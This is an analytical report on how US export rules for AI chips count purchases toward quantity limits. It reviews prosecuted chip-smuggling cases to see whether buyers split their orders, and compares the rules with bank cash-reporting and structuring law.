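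Buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, don't need a licence under the five-country requirement, provided the transactions are reported to BIS. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the American companies file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, which is probably right, since the firm covers the provision in more detail.

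Monthly reports could let BIS add up purchases from different sellers, if they include the name of the buyer's parent and the number of chips the buyer received. Suppose a US company's Malaysian subsidiary bought 2,000 chips from each of three exporters in January. BIS could learn of all 6,000 within weeks, without the exporters having to share sales records with one another. But BIS would have no limit to compare the total with, because the exclusion covers any quantity. The reports would be more useful for spotting a buyer purchasing far more than its business seemed to need.

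The exclusion gives a foreign buyer a reason to pass itself off as American rather than divide its order. Registering a company in Delaware shouldn't be enough to qualify, because the test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The seller still has to find out who the parent is. Even a genuine US company is subject to the limit on rented computing power, so a data centre it runs in Malaysia can't give covered customers more than 12 million TPP without a licence.

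Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Malaysia's rule applies when chips leave the country, whereas the US requirement also applies when they arrive. Malaysia didn't announce an exempt quantity that a company could stay under by splitting a shipment.

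### Counting past approvals, and counting a whole product

BIS also asks about quantities under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the licence exception for less powerful chips going to D:5 countries, Macau and companies with headquarters there. A related exception, *Advanced Computing Authorized* (ACA), covers exports to certain other countries where AI chips need a licence. Both also cover some powerful chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Only NAC requires the exporter to notify BIS first. BIS then either lets the shipment go ahead or tells the exporter to apply for a licence.

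The notice has to give the end user's approvals over the past 12 months and the total TPP of the cluster the chips will join. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen asks for 200 chips of 4,000 TPP each. The order is only 0.8 million TPP, but the notice might show that the firm has received four similar approvals since the spring and that the chips will bring its cluster to 10 million TPP. BIS sets no fixed limit on either figure, but an official can consider both before the chips ship.

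A shell firm would have no past approvals to list. The cluster's total could still reveal the scheme, but only if the firm reported it truthfully. BIS may also no longer require the list, since it introduced that requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The other limit is a condition of BIS's January 2026 policy of reviewing exports of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of total shipments of that product to customers in the United States. If US customers receive 400,000 H200s, customers in China and Macau can receive at most 200,000 combined.

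Chinese buyers can't get around this condition by splitting their orders, because the limit applies to the product and the total is the same however many companies buy the chips. For the same reason, the limit doesn't prevent one company from receiving most of the 200,000 through firms it controls. BIS would have to deal with that when it reviewed the individual licences.

The exporter needs accurate totals, which could be hard to get if several server makers sell machines containing the same chip. Each server maker knows its own shipments, while the chip's manufacturer knows how many chips it sold to them but may not know where all the machines went. Smuggling would also distort the ratio, because a chip that a US customer secretly sends to China still looks like a US sale. It raises the permitted number of Chinese sales by half a chip when it should count toward that limit.

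### First reactions to the November rule

Most early reactions have concerned the rule's effect on China and the chip trade, rather than how BIS adds up the 12 million TPP. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". The next day, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

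The commercial effects seem to have been quick. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. It also reported that NVIDIA had told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. These reports don't separate the effect of the rental limit from that of the new licence requirement for the five countries. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies may move training to China and keep running finished models abroad. If so, the work left abroad would be easier to split among small rentals than training is.

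BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so data-centre operators had no formal opportunity to object to the 12 million TPP figure before it took effect. They can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power as key issues to raise. An operator with several Chinese customers might reasonably ask BIS to say whether it must add their computing power together. It has less reason to ask about customers that rent from several operators, since counting across operators would make it responsible for computing power that its competitors supply.

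## What do the smuggling cases show about how buyers divide their orders?

None of the main US smuggling cases shows a buyer dividing an order of AI chips to stay under a quantity limit. In most, a company lied about who would use the chips and ordered as many as it could pay for. Some smugglers used several companies or many small shipments, but they probably did so to avoid questions or because they were short of cash.

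The smugglers had no quantity limit to stay under. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send any advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026, they could in practice send any number to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, unless they knew that the chips would be passed on to a forbidden buyer. A smuggler therefore had to lie about the user or the destination, whatever the size of the order.

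### Large orders in one false name

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around NVIDIA chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a single company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed to be the user, then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

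The $2.5 billion is what the company spent, and prosecutors don't say in the indictment that every server went to China. They give a figure for smuggled goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say servers worth at least $510 million went there.

Buying on this scale through one company meant deceiving Supermicro's compliance staff. The conspirators allegedly wrote false records and filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, some of which they later showed to a Commerce Department inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones had already left. Splitting the purchase among ten companies would have made each order look smaller, but the conspirators might then have needed ten sets of false records and ten warehouses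 to show to inspectors.

The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027. EconoTimes reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that the Taiwan manager remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself.

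In another case from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy servers for China in the names of two Thai companies. The Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers costing about $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. One defendant certified in writing that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million in January 2024.

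CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers, at a total of $61,788,560. The model number belongs to a Supermicro server that holds eight chips, so the order was for about 1,856 H100s at roughly $33,000 each, including the rest of the server. It isn't clear how this order relates to the one for 750 servers. It may have been a first instalment, but the seller had already received the larger order, so an instalment would not have hidden it.

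The sellers stopped the purchase without using a quantity limit. The server company noticed that an email about the compliance review included someone whose business was in China but nobody from the Thai buyer. The chip maker, probably NVIDIA, then tried and failed to verify the Thai user. The server company put the order on hold and returned the money.

In April 2024, the same defendant approached the same server company on behalf of a second Thai company. The Department of Justice says he wanted 500 servers, which would hold 4,000 chips at eight per server. CRN, which obtained the charging document, says he wanted 500 H100s. The second company seems to have replaced the first after the first company's order failed, and this purchase failed too. The server company could connect the two attempts because the same man made both. If he had gone to another manufacturer, it would not have known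 about the earlier order, and adding up completed sales would not have revealed it, because neither purchase was completed.

### Small companies buying inside the United States

Several of the alleged buyers were American companies that got their chips from US suppliers. Hao Global, a Houston company, agreed to buy about 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to The Wire China, citing court papers. A US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", KEDT (2025) reported. More than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China helped pay for the scheme.

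In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Its owner told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, and they were then flown to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

Hao Global's second order is the clearest example of a divided purchase in these cases. In January 2025, its owner paid a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. He named a Thai AI company as the user and agreed with Lenovo to split the order into three transactions. The first included a shipment of 32 boards.

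Dividing the order would not have kept it within the limit of LPP, the 1,700-chip exemption, though the timing looks suspicious because BIS had published LPP only days before. LPP counted everything a buyer received in a year, and the whole order came to about 38 million TPP, well over the annual allowance of 26.9 million, although a third of it alone would have been well under. The first shipment, of 256 chips, came to about 4 million TPP, which was too large to avoid LPP's advance notice to BIS. Exporters also did not yet have to comply with the worldwide licence requirement.

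Lenovo also knew about all three transactions, so dividing the order couldn't have hidden its size from the seller. A more likely reason is that Hao Global, which had virtually no assets, needed its customers to pay for one part before it could buy the next. The deposit was $1.5 million, less than 3% of the price, and Hao Global had received exactly that sum from a Hong Kong customer two days earlier.

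BIS agents intercepted the first part in Atlanta in February 2025. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty that October, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, and the court scheduled the owner's sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors have charged two other men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, and The Wire China reports that both pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, a Houston judge delayed the trial in an NVIDIA smuggling case, apparently theirs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

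Janford Realtor, in Tampa, worked on a smaller scale. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says the company never took part in a property deal and served as a front for buying chips. An electronics company in Alabama supplied chips for the scheme. Prosecutors count four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two took 400 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

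An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the 400 in the first two exports totalled about 2 million TPP, or 7% of one LPP allowance. An eligible buyer could have ordered them all at once without exceeding the limit. According to Fortune (2025), the defendants ordered through Janford and another US company, which might have made each buyer look less unusual. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025.

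ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia before sending another in December 2024. Prosecutors accuse its two operators of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Some of the 21 shipments may not have contained controlled chips. If all of them did, and the total value was between $20 million and $90 million, the average shipment was worth about $1 million to $4 million and contained perhaps 30 to 140 chips.

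That looks more like splitting than anything in the Supermicro case, but a small trader that buys stock, sells it and uses the proceeds to buy more would leave the same record. ALX was exposed by its payments, which came from companies in Hong Kong and China and never from the companies that supposedly received its goods. Investigators could see that mismatch without knowing how many chips ALX had sent in total. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in what appears to be this case (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

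The newest of these cases involves EarthMade Computer, a reseller in the same region. Prosecutors indicted its owner in September 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. One order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million. If that order was typical, the $300 million total represents about 40 orders. But resellers normally place many orders, so a large total doesn't show that EarthMade divided one purchase.

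### Why export rules could miss these purchases

Lenovo handed baseboards to a courier in North Carolina for a Texas company and a supposed US user, in what it calls a "standard U.S. domestic sale". An ordinary sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so no exemption or quantity limit applies. A seller breaks the export rules if it knows the buyer is about to export the goods illegally, but The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the smuggling scheme.

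The exporter must usually get the licence, and in several of these cases the exporter was the alleged smuggler. If LPP had been in force and Hao Global had claimed to use it, Hao Global, as the exporter, would have been responsible for collecting the foreign buyer's certificate and sending BIS a copy. A smuggler in that position could write the certificate itself, so there would be no honest exporter who might refuse a doubtful one.

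A count of exports alone would have included whatever Hao Global declared at the border. Prosecutors say smugglers in the wider Gatekeeper network declared chips as generic computer parts, which the count would have missed. Only a count that also included Lenovo's domestic sales would have shown that a company with almost no assets was ordering thousands of chips. Orders that large from such a company might have raised questions even without a limit.

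Chinese-owned companies in the United States also buy chips openly. CBS News found in November 2026 that some of them had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These deals are not necessarily smuggling, because their legality depends on where the chips go, who controls them and what licences apply.

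### Several names for one buyer

Operation Gatekeeper comes closest to smurfing. The Department of Justice says that the smugglers obtained chips not only through Hao Global's orders but also through "straw purchasers and intermediaries", meaning people or companies that buy in their own name for someone else. Workers at warehouses around New York covered NVIDIA's labels with labels from a fake company, SANDKYAN. According to The Wire China, two batches bound for a New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, so Lenovo's records alone would not have shown everything the network was collecting.

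The receiving companies were also hard to connect. The Hong Kong customer for Hao Global's second order was Fortune Global. A check of its registered ownership would have shown a single owner and no link to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. But someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary.

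Straw purchasers could have kept Chinese customers' names off the orders, let the network buy from more than one supplier, and made each order smaller. Any of these would have been useful even without a legal limit on quantity. The public documents don't show how much each straw purchaser bought, or whether anyone chose the quantities to avoid a seller's review.

Huawei used intermediaries to get chips made rather than to buy finished ones. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had used shell companies to get dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. A *die* is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Government officials told the centre that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B chip.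 Huawei's later 910C combines two dies, so that would be enough for about a million 910Cs.

The best-documented intermediary is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying it in 2024, after the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei product, and BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. It was a working company, not a shell, which probably made a large manufacturing order seem more plausible. TSMC needed a licence to make these dies for Huawei in any quantity, so using several companies would have disguised the customer without bringing any order under a limit. No public information shows how the two million dies were divided among the companies.

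The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less conclusive. According to corporate records, it separated in 2023 from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating too. NVIDIA said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that visits to its sites had found the chips where they should be. None of this proves smuggling, and Megaspeed wasn't hiding the size of its purchases, since it bought the chips in its own name.

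| Case | Split to stay under a limit? | Spread over firms to avoid suspicion? | Placed whole by one false buyer? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | No | No | Yes, in repeated large orders | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Two Thai companies | No | No; the second replaced the first | Yes, both times | Three people charged, March 2026 |
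| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | No | Possibly, in the wider network | Yes, but the second order was in three parts | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor | No | Possibly, over two US companies | Partly | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | No | One exporter, at least 21 shipments | Unclear | Two people charged; apparently one guilty plea |
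| EarthMade Computer | No | Unclear | Unclear; probably many orders | Owner indicted, September 2026 |
| Dies for Huawei | No | Reportedly | Partly, through Sophgo | Sophgo restricted, January 2025 |
| Megaspeed | No evidence | No evidence | Not established | Under investigation, October 2025 |

The "no" answers in the second column are more certain than the rest of the table, because these buyers had no exempt quantity they could use to supply China. The other answers depend on what prosecutors chose to describe. An indictment has to set out the illegal conduct, but prosecutors have no particular reason to explain why an order was for 27 servers rather than 50.

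### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Prices in the court papers allow a rough count of the chips in these cases. The 232-server order averaged about $266,000 per server, and EarthMade's 27-server order about $281,000. At $270,000 each, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would have bought about 9,300 servers, or 74,000 chips at eight per server. If the servers contained newer chips and cost twice as much, it would have bought about 37,000 chips.

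EarthMade's $300 million would have bought about another 8,500 chips, and Hao Global agreed to buy about 7,000. ALX might add 700 to 3,000, and Janford's completed exports add 400. The total is between 54,000 and 93,000 chips. It isn't an estimate of how many reached China, because agents seized some of Hao Global's chips and prosecutors don't say where all the servers in the Supermicro case ended up.

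In a smaller case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing NVIDIA's newer B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would contain 592 chips.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures include smuggling that nobody has prosecuted. The range is wide largely because they relied on open sources such as press reports and had to judge how much smuggling those sources missed. The median estimate for 2024 alone is higher than the total number of chips in all the cases above, which span about three years.

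The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals, that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, or fewer if buyers chose newer, more expensive models. Reporters see only the contracts they can obtain, so this evidence is better for showing that large sales took place than for measuring the total. Multiplying the figure by four could also overstate the annual total, because the three months followed a tightening of US controls that may have increased demand for smuggled chips.

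Neither estimate includes the number of companies that placed the orders. Smuggling 140,000 chips could take 20 schemes the size of Hao Global's or 1,400 traders with 100 chips each. Grunewald told The Wire China that he understood "quite a lot of people" to be smuggling opportunistically, some of them with a legitimate trading business. If that's right, many small orders may come from unconnected traders who noticed the same chance to make money. In sales records, these traders would look much like one buyer's recruits, and adding their orders together would wrongly treat them as one purchaser.

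### Would split orders come to light?

Prosecuted cases may be a poor sample of smuggling, because some kinds of scheme are easier to find. Suppose 100 schemes each place large orders through one company, and another 100 divide their orders among many. If investigators find and prosecute 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second, there will be ten cases of the first and two of the second. A reader who took those cases as typical would think that five in six schemes use one company, when only half do.

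These detection rates are invented, but split orders are probably harder to find. A $170 million order from an unfamiliar Thai company gives the server maker and the chip maker good reason to check who the user is. Twenty orders of $8.5 million, placed with different suppliers by companies with no obvious connection, might each get only a routine check. A supplier that became suspicious and refused would stop only a twentieth of the purchase and might never learn about the rest.

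Tips as well as large orders gave smugglers away. BIS received an anonymous email about the Thai scheme in early 2024, with screenshots of the conspirators' messages. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents "received information" about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Informants can expose a divided order as easily as an undivided one, and a scheme with more companies usually has more people who might talk. Each extra company also needs a plausible business, a bank account and someone to answer the seller's questions, so a smuggler whose first false buyer is already getting chips has good reason not to add a second.

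None of the public accounts describes an investigation that began because someone added up several companies' purchases. That could mean few smugglers divide their orders, or that nobody could have noticed when they did. Lenovo could see Hao Global's orders but not the Massachusetts vendor's sales, and BIS doesn't routinely receive records of domestic sales.

The past cases would also be a poor guide if BIS brought back an exemption for small orders. Eligible buyers could then gain from splitting an order without lying about where the chips were going, and prosecutors have so far had no reason to look for such buyers.

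## How do cash-reporting rules treat divided transactions?

A US bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and it must count smaller transactions as one if it knows they were made by or for the same person on the same day. It doesn't have to count cash that the person takes to another bank. Congress dealt with that gap by making it a crime to divide cash to avoid a report, whether the cash goes to one bank or several.

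Exceeding the limit matters less under cash-reporting rules than under the chip rules. The bank accepts the cash as usual and sends a form to the government, and the customer doesn't need permission. If a bank wrongly counts two customers as one, it files an unnecessary form, whereas the same mistake under a licensing rule could delay a lawful sale.

### What a bank counts

The form is a *currency transaction report* (CTR), which the bank must send within 15 days to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners, a CTR covers deposits, withdrawals, loan payments in cash and exchanges of notes, among other things. The bank must check the identity of the person at the counter and record whom that person is acting for. Some business customers are exempt.

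The Treasury set the cash-reporting limit in 1972 but didn't require banks to add up smaller transactions until 1987. It added that requirement because customers were dividing their cash, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The aggregation rule, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to add up each person's cash transactions over one business day. The bank must include all its US branches, so a customer who deposits $6,000 at each of two branches that day has made a reportable deposit of $12,000. The bank counts cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays under the limit for both.

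Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day's total. If a restaurant deposits $4,000 in the night safe on Saturday, $4,000 on Sunday and $3,000 over the counter on Monday, the bank must report $11,000 for Monday. The owner has done nothing wrong and usually doesn't need to do anything more.

A bank has to add transactions together only if it has "knowledge" that they are by or on behalf of the same person. In *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), FinCEN applied this test to a money transmitter. A customer gave $7,000 to each of the company's two agents on one day and asked both to wire the money to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to file a report. If the agents had worked for different companies, presumably neither company would have had to file one.

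A bank can't avoid the duty by keeping separate records for each branch, because examiners expect its systems to add up cash across the whole bank. The words "on behalf of" also cover smurfing. If four people each deposit $4,000 for the same drug dealer, the bank must report $16,000, provided it knows whose money it is. Usually it won't know, because the depositors have reason to hide it.

### Three firms with one owner

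FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated firms are independent, and common ownership alone does not overcome that presumption. It first addressed the question in *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a ruling about a "Mr. Smith" who owned three firms that sold and serviced cash machines. Each firm had its own tax number and bank account, but when one account ran short, the firms covered the withdrawal from the others, and one account paid the staff of all three. FinCEN decided that the bank should add the firms' cash transactions together because the businesses were not really separate.

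FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) extended this reasoning to other businesses. Signs that firms are not independent include having the same employees at the same address, repeatedly paying one firm's expenses from another's account, and using a firm's account for the owner's personal bills. The bank weighs these signs based on what it learns in the ordinary course of business. Once it decides the firms are not independent, it should add their transactions together from then on.

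Suppose Ms Alvarez owns a restaurant, a laundry and a car wash, each a separate company. On Monday, each company deposits $4,500 in cash, for a total of $13,500. Whether the bank must file a report depends on how she runs the companies and who brings in the cash.

| What the bank knows | Amount it counts | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| The firms have separate staff, premises and accounts, and each sends its own employee | $4,500 for each firm | No |
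| The firms are separate, but Ms Alvarez makes all three deposits herself | $13,500 by one person | Yes |
| Each firm sends its own employee, but the firms share staff and an address and pay one another's bills | $13,500 on behalf of one person | Yes |
| The firms use three different banks | $4,500 at each bank | No |

Ms Alvarez triggers a report by making the deposits herself because the rule covers transactions *by* one person as well as *on behalf of* one person. In FinCEN's example, an employee puts $5,000 into his own account and later that day puts $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report $11,000, although the money belongs to two people. GAO found that banks sometimes had trouble understanding the aggregation rules, and some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports about unrelated parties were of no use to them.

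BIS made the opposite choice in LPP, where companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance however independently they operated. Under FinCEN's approach, a conglomerate's hospital and its games studio could each have had an allowance, while five shell firms with different shareholders on paper might have had to share one if they also shared an office and a bank account. A bank is well placed to notice such links because it sees who pays whose bills. A chip seller mostly sees an order and a payment, and would have to ask buyers about any other links between them.

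A bank can also use what it knows about its customers' beneficial owners to decide which transactions to group together. It must get this information mainly through its own enquiries, because FinCEN permanently exempted US firms from the federal ownership register in August 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*).

### The offence of structuring

Suppose a man divides $27,000 in cash among three banks on one day, $9,000 at each. No bank has to file a CTR, but he may still have committed a crime under section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, which forbids structuring a transaction with "one or more" financial institutions to evade the reporting requirements. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

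The offence of structuring can cover transactions at several banks because it depends on the customer's purpose. A prosecutor doesn't need to show that any bank failed to file a required report. FinCEN's regulations define structuring to include transactions in any amount, on one or more days and in any manner, if the purpose is to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). Three deposits of $9,000 on consecutive days can count as structuring even though the bank has no duty to add them up.

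TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lists three things the government must prove:

- the person carried out acts of structuring
- the person knew that the banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000
- the person intended to evade that requirement

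A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash might deposit $9,000 every time the till fills up. She isn't structuring, even if she knows about the reports, but her bank records could look exactly like those of someone who is.

For a few months in 1994, the government also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 gambling debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank, buying a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. There was little doubt that he meant to avoid the reports, but the statute then punished only those who broke the law "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that "willfully" meant knowing that structuring itself was illegal.

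In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew it was illegal to divide cash transactions to avoid a bank's report. Few defendants admit to knowing that, and many people probably don't know it. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for violations of section 5324 later that year, so someone in Ratzlaf's position today couldn't defend himself by saying he thought dividing the money was a legal way to avoid paperwork. He could still say he had never heard of the $10,000 report or had another reason for using several banks.

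### What banks do about cash they can't see

A bank that suspects a customer of structuring must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR), generally within 30 days, if the related transactions total at least $5,000. Unlike a CTR, a SAR requires the bank to judge what the customer is trying to do.

FinCEN and four bank regulators told banks in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that they don't have to file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's transactions are close to $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a currency transaction report. This probably prevents some unjustified reports on cash businesses, such as a café that takes in about $9,500 a week. It also means that a customer who deposits $9,000 once at each of five banks may give none of them enough reason to file.

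FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* explains that this section of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. A bank worried about a customer's $9,000 deposit can ask another bank whether it has dealt with the same person. Sharing is voluntary and covers only institutions that have registered.

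More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information under 314(b) by the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 65,500 SARs that year, roughly 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. Banks may have shared information in other cases without mentioning it, but judging by this figure, most suspicions still seem to come from what a single institution can see.

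In June 2026, FinCEN tried to encourage banks to share more information with each other. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that banks may now share information in real time through electronic platforms, and that FinCEN was concerned about criminals who move between institutions to avoid detection. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples of what banks can share include several accounts with the same or similar identifying information. Many banks had been wary of sharing, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The industry wants Congress to write protection for this sharing into law, since a later administration could rewrite the guidance.

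Law enforcement agencies can also search for suspects across banks under section 314(a) of the same act, by asking FinCEN to send the suspects' names to financial institutions, which look for matching accounts and transactions. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. This works well for finding where a known suspect keeps money, but it can help against structuring only after someone suspects a particular person of money laundering or terrorism.

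Cash-reporting rules don't automatically add up small deposits at different banks. A customer who keeps every deposit below the limit doesn't appear in the currency transaction reports in FinCEN's central database. The database would contain a trace of the split only if a bank became suspicious and filed a suspicious activity report. A chip regulator that collected reports only on large orders would have the same difficulty detecting a purchase split into small orders from different sellers.

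### How much do investigators use the reports?

Financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of the CTRs probably concern ordinary businesses, since the law requires them for large cash transactions even when nobody suspects wrongdoing.

Investigators never look at most CTRs. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's own portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023, or around 9 million of 167 million. This figure leaves out agencies that download the data into their own systems, which accounted for about 96% of all searches of FinCEN's reports in the 2025 fiscal year. However, GAO also counted both kinds of access for 2023 alone, and found that agencies had opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' CTRs during that year.

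A low share doesn't by itself make the reports useless, because nobody can tell in advance which CTR will matter. An investigator who finds a suspect in 2026 may want to know about cash from 2022. The FBI could link SARs or CTRs to 47.6% of active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme and 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. Those figures show how often suspects appeared in the reports, but they don't show whether the reports helped to catch them.

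The IRS's criminal investigators report that 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 started with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both CTRs and SARs. Of those, 89.3% started with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR. SARs therefore led to about 10.4% of all new investigations and CTRs to about 1.1%, even though banks filed more than four CTRs for every SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is critical of the system, treats the 9.2% as a share of all investigations, which greatly overstates how often CTRs lead to investigations.

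By that measure, a report based on suspicion is much more useful than one based on size. But CTRs also help indirectly. The $10,000 reporting threshold gives people with cash to hide a reason to split it into smaller deposits, and that behaviour can make a bank suspicious enough to file a SAR. Without CTRs, a drug dealer could deposit $50,000 at once, and the bank would have one less sign that something was wrong.

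### Seizures from people who earned the money lawfully

The government can take structured money without convicting anyone. In *civil forfeiture*, it brings a case against the property itself and has to show only that structuring more likely than not occurred. To seize the money first, agents need a warrant based on probable cause, which IRS agents relied mainly on deposit patterns to establish.

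TIGTA found that the IRS pursued civil forfeiture of $130.6 million in 649 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, all mainly for structuring.

| Fiscal year | Investigations with seizures | Value of assets seized |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 241 | $41.0 million |
| 2013 | 227 | $51.6 million |
| 2014 | 171 | $31.8 million |
| 2015 | 22 | $6.2 million |

(Some investigations had seizures in more than one year, so the yearly figures add up to more than 649.)

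TIGTA also examined a sample of these investigations. In 231 cases, or 83% of the sample, the money came from a legal source and the auditors found no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017). The owners in those cases forfeited $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Only 9.4% of the sample involved illegal activity or illegal sources of money, and the remaining 7.5% involved lawful money but some violation of tax law.

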